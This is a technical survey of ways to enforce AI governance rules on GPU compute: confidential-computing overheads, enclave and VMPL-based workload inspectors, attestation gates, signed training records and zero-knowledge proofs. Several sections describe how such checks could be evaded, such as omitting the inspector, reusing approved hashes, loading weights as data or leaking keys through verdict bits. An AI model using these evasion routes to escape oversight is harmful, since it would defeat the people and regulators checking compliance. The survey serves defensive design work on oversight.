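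The gap between tuned and stock software on the B200 comes mainly from waiting. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode raised the time to submit one kernel from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In their test of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, each generation step made about 185 submissions. The extra time added up to 2.28 milliseconds per step, and output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens (word fragments) per second. The encryption itself used only 0.5% of the CPU's time. In a synthetic test, bundling all of a step's kernels into one recorded batch cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

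A gate that decrypts, checks and re-encrypts each submission would add delay. If it added another 12 microseconds, and none of this overlapped with other work, the vLLM test would drop to about 880 tokens per second, half the speed of the unprotected machine. Recorded batches would avoid most of this delay. With the right keys, the gate could inspect a batch once, when the driver uploads it, and afterwards only confirm that each replay refers to an approved recording.

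The flexHEG estimate of 3% for NVLink is also a poor guide to the actual slowdown. Even with Blackwell's dedicated encryption hardware, Asad and Grunseid measured a 10–18% loss of bandwidth, and small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. They attribute the whole 10–13% slowdown in training to this traffic. A guarantee processor that decrypted NVLink traffic to count operations would add to this slowdown.

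Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. Confidential mode alone stays within 2% for some well-tuned inference but already exceeds 5% for training. Nobody has published a measurement of how much overhead an admission processor that holds the keys would add.

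## Can the inspection run inside the customer's own protected environment?

If the inspector is a program inside the customer's confidential virtual machine instead of a device, it does not need a copy of the session keys, because commands and data there are in plaintext until the driver encrypts them. The customer and the rule-setter would both read the program's source code and agree on it, and attestation would show each of them that the agreed program was running. The program would examine the customer's work and send out only a verdict.

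The inspector would still be inside the trust boundary, because it can see the plaintext. But the customer could study its code in advance, and it would run on a CPU the customer already trusts. Researchers have built three similar systems. EnGarde and DEFLECTION check ordinary programs, and Honeycomb checks GPU kernels. They were designed for cloud contracts, medical records and shared GPUs, not AI governance.

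### EnGarde: only the verdict leaves

*EnGarde* (Nguyen and Ganapathy, 2017) considers the problem from the cloud company's side. A company that can read its customers' machines can scan them for malware, or catch a customer using the service to control a network of hijacked computers. Intel's SGX removes that ability for anything run in an enclave, a region of memory inside a single program that even the operating system can't read. An enclave is much smaller than a confidential virtual machine, but an inspector can't read the memory of either.

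The company and the customer could give the code to a third party they both trust. Nguyen and Ganapathy reject this because such a party is hard to find, and because a government could subpoena it for the code. They put the inspector in the enclave instead:

1. The company and the customer agree on the rules, and both examine EnGarde's code.
2. The company creates a new enclave with EnGarde already in it, and the customer verifies this through attestation.
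3. The customer sends its program to EnGarde over an encrypted channel.
4. EnGarde rejects any memory page that mixes code and data. It then disassembles the code, which means turning the raw bytes back into a list of instructions.
5. A separate module checks the instructions against each rule.
6. If the program passes, EnGarde tells the company which pages contain code. The host's operating system makes those pages executable but read-only, makes the other pages writable but not executable, and stops the enclave from growing. If the program fails, the company doesn't run it.

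Step 6 prevents a customer from passing the inspection with one program and then writing another into memory. The company learns the verdict and the addresses of the code pages. If it falsely claims that a program failed, the customer can find out by running EnGarde on the same program.

Nguyen and Ganapathy wrote modules for three rules. One checks that a program uses a particular version of a standard library by comparing a hash of each library function with the expected value. The other two check that the compiler added certain protections against hacking. All three concern how the program was built, not what it is for.

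The EnGarde paper tested the modules on seven programs, the largest being the web server Nginx, with about 262,000 instructions. On a 3.5-gigahertz processor, disassembling Nginx would take about 0.2 seconds and checking its library another 0.37 seconds. The program then runs at its normal speed because the inspection is finished.

These times are estimates, because EnGarde ran on an emulator and the researchers assumed that each SGX instruction takes 10,000 processor cycles. They used an emulator partly because the SGX chips then on sale couldn't change page permissions in hardware. On those chips, someone who tampered with the host's operating system could make the code pages writable. EnGarde also requires customers not to obfuscate their code, and they may have to include a table of function names. These requirements are reasonable because the cloud provider can refuse customers who don't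 meet them.

Nguyen and Ganapathy left the problem of covert channels for future work. EnGarde could use these hidden routes to pass information about the customer's code to the company, for example by varying how long it takes to reach a verdict.

### DEFLECTION: programs that carry their own checks

In *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020), one party owns the data, another owns the code, and neither wants to show the other what it owns. For example, a pharmaceutical company might want to search a hospital's records for drug trial candidates. The hospital won't hand over the records, and the company won't reveal its algorithm, which contains genetic markers it spent millions of dollars to discover. The hospital still needs to know that the algorithm won't leak the records.

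The researchers later renamed their system DEFLECTION, the name used in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance* (Liu, Wang and colleagues). DEFLECTION runs in an SGX enclave with a public verifier that both parties can examine and attest.

Analysing an unfamiliar program thoroughly takes a large and complicated tool, which may have bugs of its own. DEFLECTION shifts most of the work to the program's owner, who compiles the program with a modified compiler that inserts a check before each risky instruction. The verifier then only has to confirm that every check is there and that no jump can skip one. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the verifier rejects the program if a check is missing. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a safety proof that is usually much easier to check than to find.

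The compiler inserts a few instructions before each instruction that writes to memory. These compare the destination with the enclave's upper and lower limits and end the program if the destination is outside them. The enclave's location in memory isn't known at compile time, so the compiler uses placeholder limits, which the enclave's software replaces with the real ones before the program runs.

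Other inserted checks keep the program from changing its own code and restrict its jumps to a list of permitted destinations. Another ends the program if something interrupts the enclave suspiciously often, because some attacks extract secrets by causing interruptions and observing the effects. The enclave also encrypts everything that leaves it and pads messages to a fixed length. The hospital can limit the company's answer to one byte, enough to report a small number of suitable patients, or to one bit that shows whether there are any. An inspector that answers only "admit" or "refuse" also needs only one bit.

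DEFLECTION ran on a real SGX processor. The full set of checks slowed programs by about 20% on average and by 40% in the worst benchmark. Without the check on interruptions, the average slowdown was about 10%. Liu and colleagues emphasise how little code the parties have to trust. Their own part of it is less than 2,000 lines, but the libraries inside the enclave add about 65,000 more.

According to the 2020 paper, the system doesn't guarantee a correct computation, because it doesn't inspect what the program is meant to do. It also doesn't close every covert channel. An attacker might still learn something by watching the processor's shared cache, without interrupting the enclave.

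### Honeycomb: only validated kernels launch

In *Honeycomb*, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of check to GPU kernels to let applications that distrust one another share a GPU safely. They used an AMD RX 6900 XT, a gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. The customer's application and its copy of Linux run in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU. A monitor in the same virtual machine runs at a higher privilege level, where Linux can't alter it. The GPU's driver runs in another virtual machine, with a monitor that controls everything the driver sends to the card.

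Honeycomb checks each kernel when the application loads it and again at every launch. At load time, a validator disassembles the kernel and computes which addresses each memory instruction could reach. At launch, the monitor checks that the kernel's arguments satisfy the conditions the validator relied on, then places the launch in the GPU's command queue. The application can't write to the queue itself, so it can't launch a kernel that hasn't passed these checks.

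One of the researchers' examples is a kernel that fills a stretch of memory with a single number. The launch uses 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte value. Thread t of block g writes to

address = base + 4 × (256g + t)

where base is a starting address that the application chooses. The highest values are g = 127 and t = 255, which give an offset of 4 × 32,767, or 131,068 bytes. The kernel therefore writes only to the 131,072 bytes that begin at base. The validator can prove this without knowing base. At launch, the monitor only has to check that base leaves enough room in the region where the application may write.

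Honeycomb stores the kernels' code outside that region. No validated kernel can overwrite an approved one or assemble a new one in memory. On an H100, a gate that reads only commands would need Nvidia's help to get the same protection.

The researchers ran 23 applications on Honeycomb, including physical simulations, image processing and neural networks. Their speeds ranged from 11% faster than with AMD's ordinary software to 27% slower. Some ran faster because Honeycomb's replacement driver is simpler. BERT, a language model with 110 million weights, ran 2% slower. NanoGPT, a program for training language models, showed no slowdown when it fine-tuned a model with 124 million weights. Both spend most of their time on matrix multiplications, whose memory addresses follow regular patterns that the validator handles well. Validating all of NanoGPT's kernels took 162 milliseconds and only had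 to be done once.

The overhead per launch was higher. An empty kernel took 13.15 microseconds on ordinary Linux and 25.06 with Honeycomb. The extra 11.9 microseconds is almost the same as the delay assumed earlier for a gate that reads every submission to a B200. Checking the arguments accounts for very little of it, since the 41 comparisons for a matrix multiplication took only 0.04 microseconds. A better-engineered monitor might therefore be much faster.

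The validator can't handle a kernel that looks up its next address in memory, so the developer has to add a check that runs inside the kernel. NanoGPT needed 44 of these checks, along with 1,529 conditions on its kernels' arguments. The researchers wrote a script to generate the conditions. They found it harder to get the validated kernels working with PyTorch, the usual software for building neural networks, and eventually changed the software underneath PyTorch instead.

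The prototype also lacked the intended memory encryption for the virtual machine that contains the GPU driver, because the researchers had trouble connecting the GPU to it. There doesn't seem to be a version for the H100. Such a version would need a validator for Nvidia's machine code, and its monitor would have to take over the command queue from the closed-source half of Nvidia's driver.

| System | What it examines | What it establishes | Test hardware | Cost |
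|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnGarde | A CPU program | The program has an approved library or certain compiler protections | Emulated SGX | Under a second at loading |
| DEFLECTION | A CPU program with inserted checks | The program can't write outside the enclave or skip the checks | SGX processor | About 20% |
| Honeycomb | GPU kernels and their arguments | Kernels access only permitted memory | AMD gaming card | 2% on BERT, 27% at worst |

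### From memory safety to a limit on training

Honeycomb allowed both BERT inference and NanoGPT training because both workloads stayed within their permitted memory. Enforcing a governance rule would require distinguishing inference from training or measuring how much computation each workload did, and none of the three systems does either.

Counting looks like the easier extension. Honeycomb's monitor observes every kernel launch, and the arguments for a matrix multiplication include the sizes of the matrices. Multiplying an m-by-k matrix by a k-by-n matrix takes about 2mkn operations, so multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows takes about 137 billion. The monitor could keep a running total for kernels it recognises, but would have to estimate the work of unfamiliar ones from their code. The total would also cover only one virtual machine. A large training run uses many, so their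 monitors would have to exchange signed counts, as flexHEG's guarantee processors would.

Honeycomb controls where kernels write, so an inspector might use it to detect training, which has to change a model's weights. The inspector could place the weights in read-only memory and refuse any kernel that tries to write there. But a customer could get around this by loading the weights into writable memory as ordinary data, or by using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged. The inspector would need to know what the numbers in memory represent, and an analysis of addresses doesn't reveal that.

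### Monitors above the operating system

Privilege levels in AMD's confidential virtual machines protect Honeycomb's monitor from the customer's copy of Linux. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that each virtual machine has four levels, from VMPL0 at the top to VMPL3 at the bottom. For every page of memory, the hardware records whether each level may read, write or execute it. VMPL0 starts with full access and the lower levels with none. A level can grant permissions only to the levels below it, and never more than it has itself.

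A monitor at VMPL0 can therefore block an operating system at a less privileged level from accessing its memory. It can also let the operating system run approved code but not change it. Even someone with full administrative rights in that operating system shouldn't be able to tamper with the monitor.

*PS-UIE* (2026) uses this arrangement to protect the executable code of ordinary programs. It also runs a virtual TPM (a software version of the security chip in many computers) at VMPL0. The virtual TPM records and signs measurements while the machine runs. An inspector would need something similar, because the measurement taken at launch doesn't cover programs the customer loads later.

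*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that supervises AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Omega combines a privileged monitor with an H100 in confidential mode. The monitor runs at VMPL0. The software that sets up the GPU's encrypted channel runs at VMPL1, as does the program that enforces Omega's rules. The agents and the language model run at VMPL2. The rules cover which data an agent may read, which tools it may use and which other agents it may contact. Omega checks each action before it happens and records it in a log that reveals tampering. In the researchers' tests, Omega blocked a range of attacks and ran as fast as systems without confidential computing.

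Omega's rules apply to what agents do, not to the kernels that run on the GPU. But a kernel inspector could use much the same layout, with the customer's programs below the software that communicates with the GPU.

On Arm processors, *RealmEye* (2026) inspects a virtual machine from outside it, in the Realm Management Monitor, the trusted software that manages confidential virtual machines on these chips. An earlier AMD system, 00SEVen, puts its monitor at VMPL0, inside the virtual machine it watches, and so depends on the privilege levels to keep the two apart. RealmEye instead runs in a separate domain that the hardware isolates. Intel's TDX has a comparable component, the TDX module, but according to the paper, no public system is known to use it to inspect virtual machines.

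RealmEye's main advantage for governance is that the inspector isn't part of the virtual machine the customer builds. But it requires changing the trusted software beneath that virtual machine, and on Intel's processors, Intel would have to make that change.

### Leaving the inspector out

Privilege levels protect an inspector from other software in a virtual machine, but not from the person who builds the virtual machine. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that an AMD confidential virtual machine boots into VMPL0, the highest privilege level, with full permissions on all its memory. Whoever chooses the first software to start therefore chooses what runs at that level. A customer who doesn't want an inspector can build a virtual machine without one, and the GPU will work just as well.

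Attestation would reveal a missing inspector. *C8s* (2026), a paper on confidential server management, explains that the CPU's measurement covers everything from the firmware to the initial files. Leaving out the inspector would therefore change the measurement. But this helps only if somebody checks the measurement and can withhold something the customer needs.

With EnGarde, the cloud company creates the enclave, loads the inspector first and won't run a program that fails the inspection. A cloud company could do the same for GPUs by asking each virtual machine for its attestation report and detaching the GPU if the report didn't show an approved inspector. This would work with existing hardware.

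Outsiders could repeat the check. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system in which each virtual machine sends a new report to a network of validators about every 72 minutes. The CPU's signed report contains the GPU's report, so the validators can verify them together, and a regulator could do the same in their place.

The scheme is much weaker when an AI developer owns the servers, because nobody on site has a reason to detach a GPU. The regulator could see that a declared virtual machine lacked the inspector, but without another way to count the chips, it would miss a server that never sent a report.

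### Could the accelerator demand an inspector?

The GPU itself could refuse to work without an inspector. It would ask the virtual machine for attestation before accepting any work, roughly as follows:

1. The GPU sends the virtual machine a random number.
2. The CPU signs a report that contains the virtual machine's measurement, the random number, and a hash of the virtual machine's public value in the key exchange.
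3. The GPU checks the signature against AMD's or Intel's certificates and looks for the measurement on a list of approved inspectors.
4. If everything matches, the GPU completes the key exchange and accepts work.

The random number prevents the customer from reusing an old report, and the hash ties the report to one session. Without the hash, a customer could run the inspector in one virtual machine and pass that machine's report to the GPU on behalf of a second machine that has no inspector. SGX already uses this technique. For example, the report on an EnGarde enclave includes the public key that the customer uses to open the encrypted channel.

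The inspector would also have to control the session keys. If the customer's operating system had them, it could get the GPU's approval and then send work that bypassed the inspector. Omega's layout could prevent this because its GPU software runs at a higher level than the customer's programs.

The GPU would need firmware that can verify reports from two CPU makers, track revoked certificates and accept updates to the list of inspectors. A simpler version could build on the licences that O'Gara and colleagues propose. The rule-setter's server would check the virtual machine's report and issue a short-lived licence for that session, and the GPU would only have to verify the licence's signature. Either version requires Nvidia to write or sign new firmware.

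No GPU on the market appears to make such a check. In the H100 system that Gu and colleagues examined, the virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, and the GPU proves its identity to the virtual machine. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same roles for Hopper GPUs, where the GPU provides the evidence and another party judges it. Under TDISP, too, the virtual machine decides whether to accept the device.

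The startup sequence that Gu and colleagues traced suggests that the customer's software validates the GPU's attestation chain. The driver and the GPU agree on the secret behind the session keys early in the startup, before the customer decides whether to use the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, which could suggest that the GPU does the validating, but they don't say so.

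Bodea and colleagues write that Omega supports "mutual attestation" between the virtual machine and the H100. However, the H100 runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the researchers couldn't have programmed the chip to recognise their monitor. Omega's own software probably does the checking on both sides, and a customer could leave that software out along with the rest of Omega.

Even a GPU that required attestation would rely on the CPU's report. An AI developer that owns the server can physically attack the CPU. Omega's threat model excludes physical attacks, and Nvidia's excludes sophisticated ones. Still, Nvidia would have less to build than if it put the whole inspection into the GPU's firmware, because the GPU would only have to verify a signature and compare a hash. The inspector would run on a CPU with enough power to analyse a kernel.

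## Can a workload be admitted without anyone reading it?

A gate can admit a workload unread if it has other good evidence about the workload. It could check the program's hash against an approved list, which already works, but someone must have read the program earlier. It could rely on signed records of what ran, though these arrive too late to stop a job. Or the customer could prove mathematically that the hidden workload obeys a rule. Such proofs became much faster in 2026, but nobody can yet prove how a large model was trained.

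### Admitting programs by their hash

The launch measurement that reveals a missing inspector can also identify the customer's own program. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, works out the steps for a public agency that scores grant applications with a language model. The agency wants to hide its scoring instructions from applicants, who in turn want to know that it used the approved ones. For a rented GPU, the steps would be roughly these:

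1. A reviewer examines the program and puts its hash on a list. In Bicakci's design, the agency signs the list and stores it in a public log, so nobody can quietly change it later.
2. The customer starts a confidential virtual machine. The CPU hashes what it loads, which can include the model's weights and fixed prompts as well as code.
3. The gate checks the CPU's signed report, as it would when looking for an inspector, and compares the program's hash with the list.
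4. If the hash is on the list, the gate gives the virtual machine something it can't run without.

In a design that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025, a server releases keys only to a machine whose startup measurements match the expected values, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The two companies called the design a sketch. Withholding keys protects a model from thieves, but it wouldn't stop a developer from breaking a rule with its own model, because the developer already has the weights. Enforcing the rule would require withholding the GPU instead, by detaching it or refusing it a short-lived licence.

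A matching hash shows which program the machine loaded, but not what the program will do with its inputs. How much this matters depends on how general the program is. An approved image might contain Python and PyTorch and run any script the customer sends. Its hash would be the same whether the customer trained a small image classifier or a banned model. The hash of an image with one set of weights and a program for serving them is much more informative, since the customer can only send it prompts. Even then, the hash doesn't show whether the prompts ask for recipes or help with a cyberattack.

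A customer could also run an approved training program many times, starting each run from the weights that the last one produced. Even if the program stops itself after a fixed number of operations, its hash is the same every time. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer might describe the parts of one large training run as several unrelated runs.

The CPU's measurement also misses code generated later, during the run. AI software often compiles kernels as it runs, to suit the chip and the matrix sizes. The rule-setter could require kernels to be compiled in advance, or approve the compiler and trust its output. It could also check each new kernel, as Honeycomb does, but that brings back an inspector that reads the code.

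Somebody still has to read the program once. Anyone can read open-source serving software, but a reviewer of a secret training program would learn the secret unless the review took place in a sealed environment. Every update changes the hash and so needs a new approval. That is tolerable for an inference service that changes every few weeks, but not for researchers who edit their training code several times a day.

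Whoever keeps the list has a lot of power. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the agency running the program also keeps the list, and prefers an independent body. An AI developer that kept its own list would have the same conflict. But an outside body could delay a company's release by being slow to approve it.

### Signing a record of what ran

Signed records suit code that changes too often to be approved in advance and put on a list. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on records that would show how a developer had trained a model. In EQTY's approach, keys built into the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software the machine loads first. These keys also sign a temporary key, which signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor who receives the full logs can hash each item and compare it with the signed record.

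Bicakci's design produces a similar record for each grant application. It contains hashes of the original file, the text given to the model and the model's answer, together with the program's measurement and a timestamp. The sealed environment signs the record before releasing it, and an append-only log makes any later deletion detectable.

When EQTY's product, Verifiable Compute, launched in December 2024, AIwire (2024) reported that it would record all code and data used in training and inference, and check in real time for compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, EQTY Lab (2025) announced that the product was running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, over 400,000 times faster than "conventional methods". The company was probably comparing a signature with a cryptographic proof of the whole computation, which is much harder to produce. An undated case study by Hedera, a blockchain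 network that worked on the project, gives the launch date as 2026, so it is unclear how widely customers use the product. There seems to be no published test in which someone tried to cheat it.

Regulators in other fields are interested too. *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk about health regulation, proposes using EQTY's certificates to check AI tools for patient care.

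The records are useful only if somebody reads them. In the simplest arrangement that Petrie and Aarne describe, the developer hands over its logs and skilled engineers read them by hand, which takes a long time and shows the engineers the developer's secrets. The regulator could instead open the logs only after an incident, as with an aircraft's black box, or after a delay long enough for the secrets to lose their value. A language model running on the developer's premises could also read the logs and report only its conclusion.

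The logs may be much larger than Petrie and Aarne expected. They assume that each accelerator runs 10 kernels per second and that describing a kernel takes 1 kilobyte, which gives 1 gigabyte per second for 100,000 accelerators. Asad and Grunseid's measurements of text generation on an unprotected B200 imply about 185 submissions every 4.5 milliseconds, or 41,000 per second, which would make a full log about 4,000 times as large. But most of the log would be repetition, so it should compress well.

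### Spot checks on a training run

An auditor who can rerun parts of the work doesn't need a record of every kernel. Ansari describes proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves the weights at intervals and notes which data it used in between. The auditor reruns a few stretches of training and checks that each one leads from one saved copy to the next. For a large model, this takes a lot of storage and compute.

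Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, built a version with less overhead that records an entry for every update to the weights. Each entry contains hashes of the training data and the optimizer's state, and a short fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. The fingerprint is a hash of θQ, the product of each weight matrix θ and a fixed, narrow matrix Q. A change that leaves θQ the same has to alter many weights, so a developer can't make a small edit between updates undetected. Each entry also depends on the one before it, which prevents the developer from removing or reordering entries.

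The system then reruns a random sample of updates. If it reruns each one with probability p, it misses all of k false updates with probability

(1 − p)ᵏ

If the check has a 1% chance of catching each false update, it has a 95% chance of catching a developer who makes 300 of them. That is good enough for a rule about the amount of training, but less reassuring if a few updates on forbidden data would be enough to do damage.

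The overhead was modest. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A verifier can also check whether a particular piece of text was in the training data, although rewording the text would change its hash.

The signature is the weak point for governance. An obfuscated program on the developer's machine signs the entries, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or imitate it. They mainly want to make machine learning papers more trustworthy, and few researchers would go to the trouble of copying or imitating the program to fake a result, but an AI company or a state might assign a team to do it. Signing inside a confidential virtual machine would be safer.

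### Why a record can't stop a job

A record is complete only after the job has run, and it covers only machines that keep one. Petrie and Aarne note that sealed hardware makes records hard to falsify, but a developer can still run different software that keeps no records. An auditor can therefore confirm that a declared training run followed the rules, but cannot rule out undeclared runs.

Petrie and Aarne suggest linking records to licences. A chip would get its next licence only after auditors had received satisfactory evidence about the previous period. If licences lasted a week, a developer could break the rules for about a week before its chips stopped working. That is nearly as good as prevention for a training run that takes months, but it doesn't help with a job that does its harm within a few hours.

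### Proving a rule about a hidden workload

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The customer first publishes a commitment to its model, which hides the weights but prevents the customer from swapping them for others later. The customer then proves a statement about the committed weights, for example that they produced a certain answer to a certain prompt.

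*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirements for such a proof. An honest customer must always be able to produce a proof that passes, and a dishonest one must have only a negligible chance of doing so. The proof must reveal nothing except that the statement is true, and checking it must take much less work than the original computation.

Checking can take little computation because a random test exposes most false results. Suppose the customer claims that multiplying matrix A by matrix B gives C. The checker can pick a random vector r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the customer changes the 50 to 51, r = (1, 1) exposes the change, because A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94). For large n-by-n matrices, this test takes on the order of n² steps, compared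 with n³ for ordinary multiplication. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random tests and run them on commitments, so the checker never sees A or B.

The proof needs exact arithmetic, but ordinary AI software rounds slightly differently depending on the chip and on how it groups requests. The customer therefore has to run a whole-number version of the model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and found that it chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. The conversion did less harm to overall ability, as converted versions of two related models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

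### How fast the proofs have become

In late 2025, proving a single token could take most of an hour. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) gives 150 seconds per token for another system, zkPyTorch, and under 15 minutes for a whole 2,048-token sequence with zkLLM. By November 2026, two systems had produced such proofs for models with tens of billions of weights or more, which Bicakci had thought impractical in April.

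| System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler cited in *DiFR* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | About 2,646 seconds per token |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | About 111 tokens per second |

The table is only a rough guide because the researchers used different hardware and proved slightly different things. Anthropic's system, FlashProve, has a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Solberg also points out that a FlashProve proof normally confirms only one new token, given up to 1,024 tokens of context. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choices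 made in sampling.

However, Sable isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes compared with 141 megabytes for Sable's 4,096-token proof.

Both are still slow. Solberg found that a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a figure of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. A company that proved every reply would need dozens of chips making proofs for each chip serving customers. Proving a random 1% of replies would still add roughly 40–95% to the computing bill.

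Customers who are willing to reveal a little information can use a much faster check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one of several recent attempts, in which the customer commits to all the intermediate values of a computation and then opens only those along a path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-weight model, whereas proving the same model's inference with zkLLM took 388 seconds. But the customer has to show the checker the weights along that path, so frequent checks would gradually expose the model.

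### Could a proof open the gate?

A proof of inference can't be used to admit a workload at launch, because it concerns an answer that doesn't exist yet. An admission system could instead withhold the answer until the proof arrived. FlashProve works on batches of 24 sequences, and each batch would take nearly four minutes at its reported speed, so this might suit an overnight job but not a chatbot. Checking the proof also requires seeing the prompt and the reply, which is fine for the user who wrote the prompt, but a regulator checking other people's traffic would need a version that hides them too.

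Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. For example, if a company proved that its chips had generated a certain number of tokens, an inspector could estimate how much computing capacity was left for hidden training. The estimate would be loose because the proof doesn't show which chips did the work.

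Customers can prepare a proof about the model itself in advance. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor chooses a test, such as how readily a model refuses dangerous requests, and an acceptable range of scores. The auditor reveals the test questions only after the trainer commits to the weights, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score. Checking the proof takes less than half a second, which is fast enough for an admission check at launch.

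Liang and colleagues give proving times of 41–59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion, with 512 tokens of test text. They measured the main operations separately on an A100 and added up the times, so a complete run could take longer. The commitment would take about half an hour for a 13-billion-weight model, at their rate of 124–142 seconds per billion weights, but the trainer only has to do this once per model.

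The harder problem is connecting the proof to the encrypted traffic. The proof would show that some committed model had passed the test, but the gate couldn't check whether the ciphertext on the link contained that model. A customer could commit to a harmless model, prove that it was harmless, and load a different one.

Measured identity could close this gap. The customer's virtual machine would start by running a small public program, the loader, which loads weights only if they match the commitment. Attestation would show the gate that the loader was running, and the proof would show that the committed model satisfied the rule. Reviewers would have to read the loader but not the model. Nobody seems to have built this combination, and it would fail if the customer could bypass the loader, for instance by sending in other weights as ordinary data.

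### Proving the training itself

Checking a rule about training requires a proof that covers every update to the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls this substantially harder than proving inference, because training is long, often involves randomness, and requires far more computation. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen that takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a thousand steps would take about ten days.

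Liu and Sharma cite a much faster 2025 system by Sun and colleagues that takes less than a second per update for 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single update to a 400-billion-weight model could still take up to 11 hours, and large training runs involve many thousands of updates. A developer could record every update and prove only a random few, but this could miss rare violations. zkLLMPoT avoids the problem by testing only the finished model, so it can't show how much computation went into the model or which data the developer used.

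### How the routes compare

In April 2026, Ansari classed both the attestation of AI workloads and proof of training as plausible ideas that lacked working prototypes. Some working prototypes now exist, but none of these systems has been tested against a determined developer that owns the hardware.

| Route | What it reveals | What it can enforce | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved hash | Which program loaded; a reviewer has also read it | Refusal of unlisted programs at launch | Usable in a rented cloud; a developer's own chips would need new firmware |
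| Signed record | Hashes, and often full logs in an audit | Penalties, or refusal of the next licence | One commercial product and research prototypes |
| Proof about a finished model | The model's design and test score | Refusal of unproven models at launch, if something ties the proof to the loaded weights | Timings for separate operations, up to 13 billion weights |
| Proof of inference | The prompt and the reply | Holding back an answer until the proof arrives | Working prototypes, at 41–95 times the cost of inference |
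| Proof of training | Potentially only that the run obeyed the rule | A limit on computation or data | Small networks only |

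## What would the customer reveal, and what would justify trusting the inspector?

An inspector that applies rules to plaintext can see the customer's code, data and weights, but it may need to send out only one bit per job, "admit" or "refuse". The customer has to worry about how much those bits could leak and whether the inspector could send out the plaintext another way. The rule-setter worries that the inspector will admit jobs it should refuse. Petrie and Aarne treat these as separate design goals for flexHEG, which should have no backdoors for secret surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders get around the rules.

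### How much a verdict can carry

A million one-bit verdicts a day can carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. A model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 60 gigabytes, so leaking it this way would take about 1,300 years. But an encryption key may be only 256 bits long. A dishonest inspector could leak such a key in 256 verdicts, which would take about 22 seconds at that rate, and anyone who had stolen an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it.

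To carry that much, about half the verdicts would have to be refusals, and customers would notice at once. An honest inspector would refuse far fewer. If it refuses a share p of launches, each verdict can carry on average at most

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. H is the entropy of the verdicts, a measure of how hard they are to predict. If the inspector refuses one launch in a thousand, H is about 0.011 bits, and a million verdicts carry about 1.4 kilobytes. A dishonest inspector that kept to the same refusal rate would need about 22,400 verdicts to leak a 256-bit key. That is 32 minutes' worth, and only about 22 of them would be refusals.

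Reporting a verdict on every kernel would let much more data leak. A B200 generating text can launch about 41,000 kernels a second, so each chip could leak up to 443 megabytes a day. A thousand chips, each leaking a different part of the 60-gigabyte model, could in principle leak all of it in a little over three hours. The gate can refuse individual kernels without reporting the refusals outside, so it makes sense to send the rule-setter one verdict per job.

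### Rules that extract secrets

A malicious rule makes the verdict depend on the customer's secret instead of on whether the job is permitted. Each verdict then reveals up to one bit of the secret, and enough verdicts reveal all of it. Anyone who can write the rules and see the verdicts could do this, even if the inspector works as designed.

A customer who can read the rules should spot one that refers to an encryption key. Misuse of ordinary rules is harder to detect. For example, a rule-setter that can change the cap on the size of a training run at any time could work out the run's actual size by raising or lowering the cap after each verdict. Ten verdicts would narrow the range to 1/1,024 of its original width, and no single rule in the series would look suspicious. If the cap could change only once every three months, the same search would take two and a half years.

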